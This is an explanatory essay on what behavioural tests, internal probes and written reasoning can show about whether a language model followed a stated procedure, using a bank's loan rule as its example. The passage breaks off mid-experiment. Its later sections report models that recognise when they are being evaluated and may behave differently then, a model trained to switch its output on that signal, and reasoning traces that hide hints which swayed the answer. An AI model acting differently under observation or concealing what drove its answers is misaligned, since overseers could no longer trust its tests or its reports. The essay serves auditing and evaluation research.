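# Behavioural testing and proof of process: what it would take to show that an AI system followed a defined reasoning path

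## What does following a reasoning path mean?

Behavioural testing compares an AI system's outputs on a set of inputs with the answers a correct procedure would give. A system can pass by following the procedure or by some other method that happens to give the same answers. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers argued about this distinction for decades before anyone built large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The distinction now matters in practice because people give these models written rules and expect the rules to determine the answers.

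Suppose a bank puts a loan rule in a model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The rule tells the model to divide the applicant's monthly debt payments by monthly income and refuse the loan if the ratio exceeds 0.40. If it doesn't, the model should refuse the loan if the applicant missed three or more payments in the past twelve months, and otherwise approve it. An applicant with monthly debt payments of 1,800 and an income of 4,000 has a ratio of 0.45, so the model should refuse the loan. An applicant with the same income, debt payments of 1,200 and one missed payment has a ratio of 0.30, so the model should approve it.

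The loan rule is a *reasoning path*, a procedure stated in advance that specifies which intermediate quantities to compute (here the ratio and the count of missed payments), in what order, and how each depends on the others.

Now suppose a second model receives the same prompt but decides by postcode. In its training data, people from certain districts carried more debt and missed more payments, so the model refuses applicants from those districts and approves nearly everyone else. Suppose it agrees with the rule on 97 of every 100 ordinary applicants. A bank that checked thirty files at random would find no disagreement about four times in ten. The model wrongly refuses careful borrowers in poor districts and wrongly approves overstretched ones in rich districts, but a small sample may contain neither.

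Other rivals reach the same decision as the rule for any applicant with some income, but do not follow the path as the bank wrote it. One multiplies income by 0.40 and checks whether the debt is larger, so it never forms a ratio. Another checks missed payments first and the ratio afterwards. If the only output is "approve" or "refuse", a *black-box test*, which uses only the inputs given to a system and the outputs it returns, cannot distinguish either rival from a system that follows the bank's path. Distinguishing them requires *process evidence*, which is evidence about the computation that produced an output, beyond the output itself.

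### Where in a language model a path could be

A language model processes text as *tokens*, each a word or a fragment of one. Training sets the model's *weights*, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that stay fixed while the model is in use. Given a prompt, the model combines the tokens with its weights, layer after layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*, which produces a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass.

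If the model must answer with a single word, any ratio it computes exists only in the activations. Often, though, the model writes a *chain of thought*, intermediate text before its final answer, and the characters "0.45" then become part of the input to every later pass. Some or all of the path can therefore run through the written text. It can also run outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the code that wraps around a model, builds its prompts and calls its tools. If the bank's harness sends the division to a calculator, the calculator performs that step without using the model's weights.

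Whoever holds the weights can record every activation and change any of them. Nobody has that kind of access to a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that for artificial networks the only limit on observation and experiment is how much computation the tools demand. (A bank that rents a model over the internet has no such access, and must rely on someone who does.)

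The basic experiment is *activation patching*, in which a researcher overwrites an activation in one run with its value from another run and sees what changes. Suppose two applicants live at the same postcode, earn 4,000 a month and have missed no payments, but the first makes debt payments of 1,800 a month and the second 1,200. The researcher runs the model on the first applicant and saves the activations at one place in the network. She then runs it on the second applicant and writes in the saved values at the same place. If the decision flips from "approve" to "refuse", that place carries information that the decision depends on. The flip does not show that this information is the ratio of debt payments to income, because the applicants also differ in the debt payments themselves, and the decision of a model that used only those would flip too.

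### Five claims

"The model followed the rule" can mean five different things, and each can be a claim about a single run or about every run in a stated set.

| Claim | One run | Every run in a stated set |
|---|---|---|
| **Output claim**: the system's answers agree with those the reasoning path would give | The model refused this applicant, and so does the rule | Model and rule agree on every application in the set |
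| **Trace claim**: the steps the system writes down match the reasoning path | The model wrote "1,800 ÷ 4,000 = 0.45, above 0.40" and then "refuse" | The written steps match the path on every application |
| **Dependence claim**: the written steps caused the answer | The model refused because of the written 0.45 | The written steps cause the decision every time |
| **Implementation claim**: the network's internal computation carries out the reasoning path | The activations formed the ratio and compared it with 0.40 on the way to this refusal | The same internal procedure produces every decision |
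| **Execution claim**: a particular model, run on a particular input, produced a particular output | This model, given this file, returned this refusal | Every decision in the bank's records came from this model and the matching file |

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. If the postcode model writes out a flawless calculation that plays no part in its decision, the trace claim is true and the dependence claim is false. If a model mistakenly writes 0.38 for an applicant whose ratio is 0.45, and approves the loan because of that mistake, its decision depends on the written steps even though they are wrong. A model that answers in one word produces no trace but may still compute the ratio internally. The execution claim can be true in all of these cases, since it concerns only which model ran and on what.

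If a network carries out the whole path, including the final step, on every input in a set, then its answers on that set match the path's. But the answers can also match when the network doesn't carry out the path, as the multiplying rival shows.

Some claims become much easier to establish when they are narrowed to one run, but others remain nearly as hard. A log can show whether the model refused and what it wrote, but not whether the written 0.45 *caused* the refusal, because that depends on what the model would have done had the text read 0.35. To find out, someone has to change the text and run the model again. The same is true of claims about implementation. On Geiger and colleagues' account, a network implements a procedure only if the two match in what would happen under interventions as well as in what did happen, so even the claim that the model used the ratio this once depends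 on runs that never took place.

The stated set matters just as much, because a claim about "every run" means little until someone specifies which inputs it covers. If debts and incomes are whole numbers from 1 to 20,000 and missed payments run from 0 to 12, there are 5.2 billion combinations, even before varying the postcode, the applicant's name or the wording of the file.

### Proof and evidence

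A proof is deductive, so its conclusion must be true if its assumptions are. Evidence raises confidence in a conclusion, but the conclusion could still be false. The everyday phrase "proof that the model followed the rule" often doesn't distinguish between the two.

How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rival it is compared with. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, proposes that a piece of data bears on a choice among theories only if it gives grounds to prefer at least one of them to another. He admits that he has no argument for this, but the arithmetic of probability supports it. Suppose that the model agrees with the rule on 100 ordinary applicants chosen at random. A perfect rule-follower would certainly do so, while the postcode model would do so with probability 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 0.05. The test therefore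 multiplies the odds of the rule over the postcode model by about 21. It does not change the odds of the rule over the model that multiplies income by 0.40, and testing a million more applicants would not change them either.

Proof also has limits. If an engineer fixes the wording of the file, runs all 5.2 billion combinations and finds no mismatch, she has proved the output claim for that set, assuming that her checking program is correct, that the software picks tokens without any randomness, and that the bank uses the exact weights she tested. Each assumption needs its own support, which will usually be evidence. Her proof makes the implementation claim more likely, because it rules out a postcode model that errs anywhere in the set, but does not establish it, because the multiplying rival remains possible. Readers of any "proof" can usefully ask which of the five claims it proves.

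### Quine's schoolboys and Block's machine

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two quite different grammars of English that define the same infinite set of correct sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's behaviour, because fitting is true description, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it, because "guiding is a matter of cause and effect". Quine added that a rule guides someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it.

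Quine criticised a position he attributed to Noam Chomsky and his followers, that native speakers implicitly follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. He asked what could show that speakers follow that grammar rather than another that yields the same sentences. Quine argued that any answer had to connect with what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances, beyond accepting or rejecting sentences. He allowed that a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences might count. Asking speakers which grammar they follow would not help, because nobody yet had a criterion for answering that question. Quine left open that clearer criteria might persuade him. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments, but disagrees with it.

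A language model can state the loan rule because the rule is in its prompt, so it passes the part of Quine's test that native speakers fail. Whether the rule causes the model's behaviour remains an open question. Asking the model whether it used the ratio is much like asking the natives, because the reply is another output that needs explaining. But activation patching makes it possible to change an intermediate quantity directly and observe the behaviour that follows, an option Quine did not discuss. This creates an observable circumstance in which rules that agree on every ordinary input can imply different results.

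Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case of the same gap. The number of conversations that two people could type within an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout, and storing the list in a machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, searching for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine can hold a sensible conversation whatever anyone types, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies comes from the programmers who thought of them. Block concluded that no capacity for sensible behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, and that how a system produces its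 behaviour matters too.

Block denied that this merely redefines "intelligent". He gave the example of a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones plays superbly, but anyone who learns his method stops calling him a genius, and does not feel that the word has changed its meaning. Block's argument excludes only one sort of process. It does not require intelligent beings to process information as humans do, and he admitted that he could not say exactly what richer processing involves.

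A table for the loan rule could be built now, unlike Block's table of conversations, which could exist only in principle. With one bit per decision, its 5.2 billion entries take up 650 megabytes, which fits on a compact disc. A device that looks up debt, income and missed payments in this table satisfies the output claim on every run in the set without doing any division, though whoever filled in the table presumably did some. The question is also easier for a reasoning path than for Block's case, because the bank has written down the procedure it wants and nobody has to define intelligence.

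### Weak and strong equivalence

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, gave psychology a vocabulary for this. Two programs are *weakly equivalent* if they return the same outputs for the same inputs. *Strong equivalence* demands more, and Buller, who draws on Pylyshyn, spells it out for two procedures P1 and P2. They must be weakly equivalent, and for any system that can run both:

- every intermediate state S that the system occupies in running P1 has exactly one counterpart f(S) in running P2;
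- if P1 takes the system from S₁ to S₂, then P2 takes it from f(S₁) to f(S₂).

Buller takes an example from Owen Flanagan in which a computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. Anyone who had stopped testing at 5 would have concluded that it repeats its input. The computer might be computing (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, or it might be computing the same product and then adding 2n − n instead of n. The two procedures give the same output for every n, but the second includes a doubling and a subtraction that the first lacks. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about which states the machine goes through, so at most one can be true.

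Buller has the stronger argument, at least about which path a machine took. In *Chomsky and Representational Realism*, a 1988 talk, Pylyshyn recalled that computers had shown concretely what "internalizing a rule" might mean. Which of Flanagan's two procedures a computer runs is a fact about the computer, even if we can never tell from its printed answers.

But the definition needs a decision about what counts as a state. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, called this the choice of a level of aggregation, and thought it among the hardest problems in modelling the mind. Steps that are too large hide the interesting work, while steps that are too small make the order in the process hard to see. For example, the loan rule treats "divide debt by income" as one step. A system that performs long division digit by digit takes many, which the bank would presumably accept.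 A reasoning path therefore has to be defined at a specific level of detail, or there is no fact about whether a system followed it.

Psychologists could not overwrite a thought, so they looked for indirect signs of intermediate states. One method has people think aloud while they solve a problem. Pylyshyn valued this method but warned that subjects may rationalise after the fact and that they miss steps, so failure to mention a step is poor evidence that it did not occur. Both warnings also apply to a model's chain of thought. Buller describes an experiment in which Saul Sternberg got a clearer result from timing. Sternberg showed people between one and six digits for 1.2 seconds, and two seconds later asked whether a given digit had been among them. People would give the same answers whether they stopped searching when they found the digit or always searched the whole list. Reaction times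 grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it, which suggests that people searched the whole list every time.

Answers alone can sometimes be evidence of the procedure that produced them, if they include mistakes, because two procedures that agree on every correct answer may still produce different errors. Pylyshyn cites research on children's subtraction that relied entirely on errors. It found that mistakes that looked like random, silly slips followed from detailed rules the children were applying.

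### The objection that only behaviour matters

Many people consider all this irrelevant. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that a robot that behaves in every essential way like a speaker of a language has as much claim to implicit knowledge of that language as a human does, however different its internal workings. A similar instinct leads Flanagan to tolerate equivalent programs. On this view, if a bank's model gives loans to the right people, the bank has no reason to care how the model chooses them.

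For some purposes, the route a model took to its answer should not matter. If a clerk recomputes every ratio in a spreadsheet before the bank acts, the model's route makes no difference to any applicant. The same is true wherever someone can easily check each answer, or where tests have covered every input the model will receive. Lawrence and Maasch (2025) partly agree in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*. They use "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves like a reasoner but lacks valid internal reasoning, and they argue that correct answers are not sufficient to show that reasoning took place. But they also hold that developers must work out which uses require a real reasoner and for which a zombie will do. Their question is broader than the bank's, which is whether the model followed the path in the prompt, because they count any exact application of rules as valid reasoning. A model that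 applied a postcode rule exactly would meet their definition even if it ignored that path.

The objection is weaker when a bank tests a model on last year's applicants and uses it to lend to next year's. If a new housing estate brings high earners into a poor district, the postcode model will refuse them, while a model that computes the ratio will not. A defender of behavioural testing can reasonably answer that the test set should have included these newcomers, but the bank would then have to anticipate every such change. If it knew the path the model followed, it could predict the result even for applicants nobody thought to test.

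Some questions also can't be answered by adding more test cases. Suppose an applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and four missed payments asks the bank which of the two led to her refusal. Under the rule as written, it was the ratio, because the rule refuses her before it reaches the missed payments. A rival system that takes the steps in the opposite order would refuse her for the missed payments instead. The two systems give the same decision on every possible file, so to answer her truthfully, the bank needs to know something about the process its system followed.

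## What can black-box testing show about the path?

Black-box tests can show that a system did not follow a path, and they can establish an upper limit on how often it gives wrong answers. A bank can do both with a model it rents, because neither requires access to the weights.

To look for a violation, the bank can take one applicant's file and change only the postcode. The loan rule never mentions postcodes, so both versions should get the same decision. If they don't, at least one decision is wrong. That could be chance, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness and may return different answers to the same file. The bank therefore runs each version 50 times. If the model refuses the applicant 47 times at one postcode and twice at the other, chance is not a plausible explanation. The decision depends on something the rule leaves out, and the claim that the model follows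 the rule on every run is false.

A single mismatch refutes a claim about every run, but no comparable experiment could show that the claim is true. A match rules out only the alternative reasoning paths that would have given the wrong result for that file.

Someone defending the model could call a mismatch a slip, like that of a clerk who follows the rule but misreads a 3 as an 8. This explanation is reasonable for a few scattered errors, but not for errors that correlate with postcode, because there is no reason to expect arithmetic slips to be more common in certain districts.

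### How many files are enough?

Suppose the bank runs 3,000 files chosen at random from last year's applications, and the model agrees with the rule on all of them. If the model's true disagreement rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A model with any higher rate would produce at least one mismatch in more than 95% of such tests, so the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 0.1%. That is good enough for many purposes, but a lender that decides a million applications a year could still make about 1,000 wrong decisions at that rate.

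A rival that departs from the rule on 1 file in 10,000 would have about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) of getting through 3,000 random files without a mismatch. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives ln(1/η)/ε as the number of random tests needed to catch a behaviour that occurs at rate ε, where η is the probability of missing it that the tester accepts. With a 5% chance of a miss, this comes to about 30,000 files for a rate of 1 in 10,000 and about three million for a rate of 1 in a million.

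These figures apply only to files like the ones the bank sampled. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was seldom tested in snow and is then bought by someone who lives in a snowy region. The paper also proves a lower bound on how far off an estimate can be in such cases. Suppose some condition holds in a fraction ε of test inputs but in a larger fraction δ of real ones, and the model's error rate is higher by L when the condition holds. Then any method of estimating the error rate in real use from m random tests has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. If the condition holds in 1 test file in 10,000 but in half of real files, and the model always errs when it holds and never otherwise, the worst-case expected error after 3,000 tests is at least 9 percentage points.

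Choosing each file based on earlier answers doesn't help if the troublesome files are scattered at random, because every new choice has the same small chance of hitting one. If someone deliberately plants a hidden behaviour, cryptographic results suggest that it may be impossible to find with any feasible amount of black-box testing.

### Tests that bear on the procedure

A tester who has a specific rival process in mind can do much better than random sampling. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI agents need tests of this sort because systems with equal scores may reach them by different routes. They cite a study by Raffin and colleagues, who compared walking controllers trained by trial and error with a simple oscillator that ignores its sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers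 got much worse and the oscillator's performance didn't change. The experiment measured only behaviour, but it showed which controllers used their sensors, which is a fact about process.

The loan model allows similar experiments with *paired inputs*, two files that differ in one chosen respect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, recommend using both changes that should matter and changes that should not. Reordering the lines of a file should not change the decision. For an applicant who earns 4,000 and has missed no payments, raising the monthly debt payments from 1,600 to 1,601 should turn an approval into a refusal. At an income of 2,000 the switch should come between 800 and 801, and at 10,000 between 4,000 and 4,001. If the switch comes at the right amount for several hundred incomes and in many districts, the postcode model is no longer a serious candidate.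 These tests don't rule out the rival that multiplies or the one that checks missed payments first. Kim and Kim also warn that it can be hard to change only the intended thing. Changing the postcode, for example, can also create a mismatch with the street address, and the model could react to either.

Some rivals leave *characteristic errors*, like those that revealed how children were doing subtraction. For example, a model might divide debt by income, round the ratio to two decimal places and only then compare it with 0.40. An applicant with an income of 4,000 and debt payments of 1,610 has a ratio of 0.4025, so the rule refuses her, but the model rounds to 0.40 and approves her. If a tester drew files evenly from all 5.2 billion combinations, only about 1 in 1,700 would expose the mistake, whereas a tester who had thought of rounding could expose it with a single file. Wrong approvals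 at every ratio between 0.400 and 0.405, and nowhere else, would be good evidence that the model forms a ratio and rounds it. But a model that compares the debt with 0.405 times income, without ever dividing, makes exactly the same errors, so the tester would have to judge which of the two is more likely to have come out of training.

Inputs far from the training data help rule out rival explanations in which the model relies on resemblance to past cases. The postcode model has no data on a made-up postcode, and an applicant who earns 40 million a month resembles few earlier ones. A correct answer on such inputs is evidence that the model uses some general procedure, but doesn't identify which one. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, since a model could follow the path and still make a mistake when dividing eight-digit numbers. The tester also needs to know what the training data contained,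 which outsiders often don't.

A tester can also change the evidence partway through. After the model refuses an applicant with debt payments of 1,800 and an income of 4,000, the bank tells it that a payment of 600 was entered twice. The ratio falls from 0.45 to 0.30, so the model should now approve the applicant. Kim and Kim consider a revision convincing if it changes only the part of the answer that the new evidence bears on. They distinguish revising from trying again, because a system that generates new answers until one succeeds may reach the same result. A tester should therefore give a system that revises and one that retries the same number of attempts, and include corrections that ought to change nothing, such as a misspelt surname. Even from a perfect record on these tests, a tester can't tell whether the model recalculated the ratio or used some other quantity that falls when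 debt falls. Kim and Kim accept that behavioural experiments do not identify a model's full internal mechanism.

The bank could learn more from the same tests if it required the model to state its reason for each refusal. The two orders of checking would then give different reasons for refusing the applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and four missed payments. This helps only if the stated reason is the real one, which testers can investigate by editing the written reasoning and seeing whether the decision changes.

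### Hypotheses that no finite test can separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states a general theorem about what tests leave open. The paper concerns alignment, which here means whether a model behaves as intended in all circumstances, including those nobody tested. A hypothesis, in this framework, specifies how the model would act after any possible history of interaction. It may also make the model's actions depend on a signal correlated with being under test, such as a phrase that appears only in evaluation prompts. The theorem makes three assumptions:

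- The evaluator observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some that make behaviour depend on the signal.
- Two different hypotheses agree on every tested history but disagree on some others.

Therefore, no test restricted to those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses better than guessing, however the results are scored. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of an observed history as the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's moves, averaged over the values that the signal takes during testing. The model's moves have the same probabilities under both hypotheses on every tested history, so every possible set of results also has the same probability under both.

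The theorem follows almost entirely from the last assumption, because an evaluator can't tell apart two hypotheses that agree on everything she can see. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as illustrative and conditional. Its importance depends on whether such pairs of hypotheses occur in practice.

Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with about 3 billion weights, on roughly 1,500 examples to print one label when the prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced real use. The model chose correctly on every new request, which shows that a network can contain such a switch. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model printed the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in most cases it printed neither label. A tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd. Santos-Grueiro also concludes that we cannot rely on training's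 tendency to find simple solutions to exclude switches. That is less convincing, because the training examples called for a switch and so reveal little about how often one arises when nobody trains for it.

For the output claim, the theorem also applies to a reasoning path whenever the tests leave out some files. One can always describe a rival that matches the loan rule on every tested file but differs on an untested one, without needing a signal. Running all 5.2 billion files would rule out such a rival, unless live files contained something the test files lacked, such as a customer reference number.

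The multiplying rival would still pass, so the implementation claim would remain open. Santos-Grueiro's proof covers that rival too, because it uses only the agreement between the hypotheses. But a reasoning path is harder to test for than the theorem suggests, because the theorem's two hypotheses disagree somewhere that a tester might eventually find, whereas here there is no disagreement to find.

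But two hypotheses that testing can't distinguish may not be equally probable, since one may have been much more likely from the start. A model could plausibly pick up a postcode shortcut from its training data, but it is much harder to see why one would follow the loan rule for everybody except applicants born on 29 February. A bank could sensibly ignore that second possibility, even though 3,000 clean files might not have excluded it.

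### Models that can tell a test from real use

Extrapolating from tests is safer when nothing in the input reveals that it is a test. Santos-Grueiro derives that, if testing and real use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2·I(Z;R)). Here Z is what the model sees, R is the setting (test or real use), and I(Z;R) is their *mutual information*, a measure of how much Z reveals about R. If Z reveals nothing about R, every action has the same probability in both settings. If Z fully reveals R, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, but even 0.02 nats allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

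When asked, recent models can tell evaluations from real use at rates well above chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which came from real use (333). They report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families. Part of the signal is unrelated to testing, because the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

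The distinction also shows up in activations. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 open models with up to 32 billion weights. He used a *probe*, a simple calculation that tries to read a fact from a model's activations. The probe usually separated tests from real use better than the models did when he asked them directly. The clearest case was a Llama model with 1 billion weights, where the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 while the model's own answers were right 51% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.7 in all six models it covers. In Manek's data, the signal was not reliably stronger in bigger models, and within the Gemma family it weakened with size. He stresses that a probe shows that information is recoverable, not that the model uses it.

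A developer therefore can't be reassured when a model doesn't mention being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety evaluations and in live traffic, except in one evaluation, which covered attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

It is less clear whether models act on this recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1 percent, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had limited effect on their behaviour. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about the test could reduce a model's covert actions and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*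 (2026) covers 37 open models and argues that claims about safety can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. The evidence for recognition is much stronger than the evidence for a general change in behaviour, and most of it comes from chat, coding and safety tests rather than from anything like loan files.

Even if the bank's model has no tendency to deceive anyone, it may reason differently on test files than on real ones. Test files written for the purpose tend to have round numbers, complete fields and tidy wording. If the model works through the ratio on such files but uses a shortcut when the paperwork is messy, a clean test result won't carry over to real applications, even when debts and incomes have the same distribution in both. The best remedy is to draw test files from live applications and send them through the same system. This makes Z uninformative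 about R, but it doesn't help with next year's applicants, who may differ from this year's.

### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access that a developer can give an auditor.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use on the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Change the postcode and compare decisions |
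| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | See whether a postcode shifts the probability of refusal without changing the decision |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis indirectly, without copying the weights | Patch activations on the developer's servers |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Search the whole network for a place where the postcode matters |
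| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and details of deployment | Find out whether the harness does the division, or whether past refusals followed postcodes |

They argue mainly that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Queries reveal the failures they happen to trigger, while understanding the computation can provide evidence that certain failures won't occur. Their example is a model that might pander to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering. An auditor with access to activations can also check whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If it can't, she has stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. The same check would work for postcodes, although a classifier may fail because it is too simple to find information that is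 present.

Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without changing its underlying reasoning. A black-box auditor also can't separate the model from any filters around it. For the bank, a correct refusal might therefore come from a filter that isn't part of the defined path.

These arguments show that deeper access allows more kinds of evidence, but not that the evidence will be conclusive. Casper and colleagues describe the interpretation of internals as imperfect and its extension to large networks as an open problem. Santos-Grueiro argues that internal measurements can separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, but only if the hypotheses differ in the quantities measured. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for firm guarantees.

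Black-box audits remain common because they are cheap, work on any model that answers queries, and can test the product that customers use. Developers also have reasons to withhold deeper access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and an audit might expose weaknesses that damage a company's reputation or create legal liability. As of early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no external audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone much beyond black-box access. A year later, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) found that external assessments were still mostly black-box. Tlaie and Farrell considered visits to the developer's premises the best format but not yet feasible, and remote access exposes the model to theft and tampering, including by states.

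Casper and colleagues think developers can manage these risks. An auditor could send her analysis to the developer's servers and receive only the results, or work in a secure room on site under a confidentiality agreement. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose roughly 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, who handle sensitive records under strict rules. A developer could also keep the weights secret and issue a cryptographic certificate of the model's score on an audit dataset, but that score would still be a black-box result.

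## Does a model's written reasoning show the path it took?

A model's written reasoning is good evidence of which steps it stated, but much weaker evidence that those steps produced its answer. The bank can check the trace claim by reading the reasoning. If the model writes "1,800 ÷ 4,000 = 0.45, above 0.40, so refuse", a short script can compare the numbers with the file, redo the division and check the order of the steps. The bank could run the script on every decision without access to the model's weights.

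Reading the trace can't settle the dependence claim. To settle it, the bank needs to know the *trace faithfulness*, the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful because the written steps don't influence the answer, or because something the model never mentions also influences it.

Researchers often take faithfulness for granted. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the preceding year that built chain of thought into a model or dataset, 244 treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the 42 medical papers, 16 did.

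### Hints that models use but don't mention

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises two 2023 studies that shaped this research. Turpin and colleagues found that models could be swayed by features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert without ever mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

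In a typical hint study, the tester asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The tester excludes cases in which the model ignores the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length does not indicate candour. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the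 time.

These rates don't apply to every model. Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The measurement is also rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

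Reasoning models write a block of thinking and then a separate answer, and some providers show customers only the answer, so it matters which text the bank can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of them. In 11.8% of cases, neither the thinking nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

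A hint test on the loan model could use the postcode as the hint. A hint is less able to influence the result unnoticed here than in a multiple-choice question, because the loan rule determines the decision once the numbers are known. If changing the postcode flips the decision, at least one of the two traces must contain a wrong step or end in a decision that contradicts its steps, and the bank's script would detect either error.

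Written reasoning can more easily differ from the path the model took when the file calls for judgement. Suppose the file lists an irregular bonus, and the rule doesn't specify whether bonuses count as income. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can nudge such choices while the written reasoning remains plausible. The model might count the bonus for applicants in rich districts and leave it out for those in poor ones. Each trace would look reasonable by itself, and only paired inputs with different postcodes would expose the bias.

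### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

Hint tests count every omission as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the trace may just be incomplete, because a network spreads its computation over a huge number of activations and a few sentences can't report all of it.

They first reproduced the usual result on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, so those traces had affected the answer even though they omitted the hint. In a further analysis, they found that an unmentioned hint could affect the answer partly by changing what the model wrote.

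Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is less convincing. When they allowed 16 attempts per question, one model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in close to 90% of cases. They took this as a sign that the written reasoning was compressed rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach that figure, and a bank acts on one trace, not the most complete of 16. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answer.

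If a model's written reasoning omits a factor that affected the decision, the written steps may still have affected it too. But if the omitted factor is the postcode, the bank's claim fails, because a reasoning path specifies everything the decision may depend on.

### Editing a step and patching it

A researcher can test directly whether an answer depends on a written step by changing that step and seeing whether the answer changes in the way the changed step implies. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this on the same problems both by editing the text and by patching activations. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, open models with about 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights.

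Each problem gives the model a list of made-up facts and asks it to follow a chain of two to six lookups, or *hops*. A two-hop problem might ask for the teacher of the neighbour of Velk, with these facts among others:

- The neighbour of Velk is Dorrin.
- The teacher of Dorrin is Pamlo.
- The teacher of Suvik is Brenno.

The model should write "Dorrin" as its first step and then answer "Pamlo". It can't know this from its training data, because the names are invented. For every hop, the researchers also built a version of the problem with one fact changed. For example, if Velk's neighbour were Suvik, the answer would be Brenno. So they know which new answer to expect before they change the first step.

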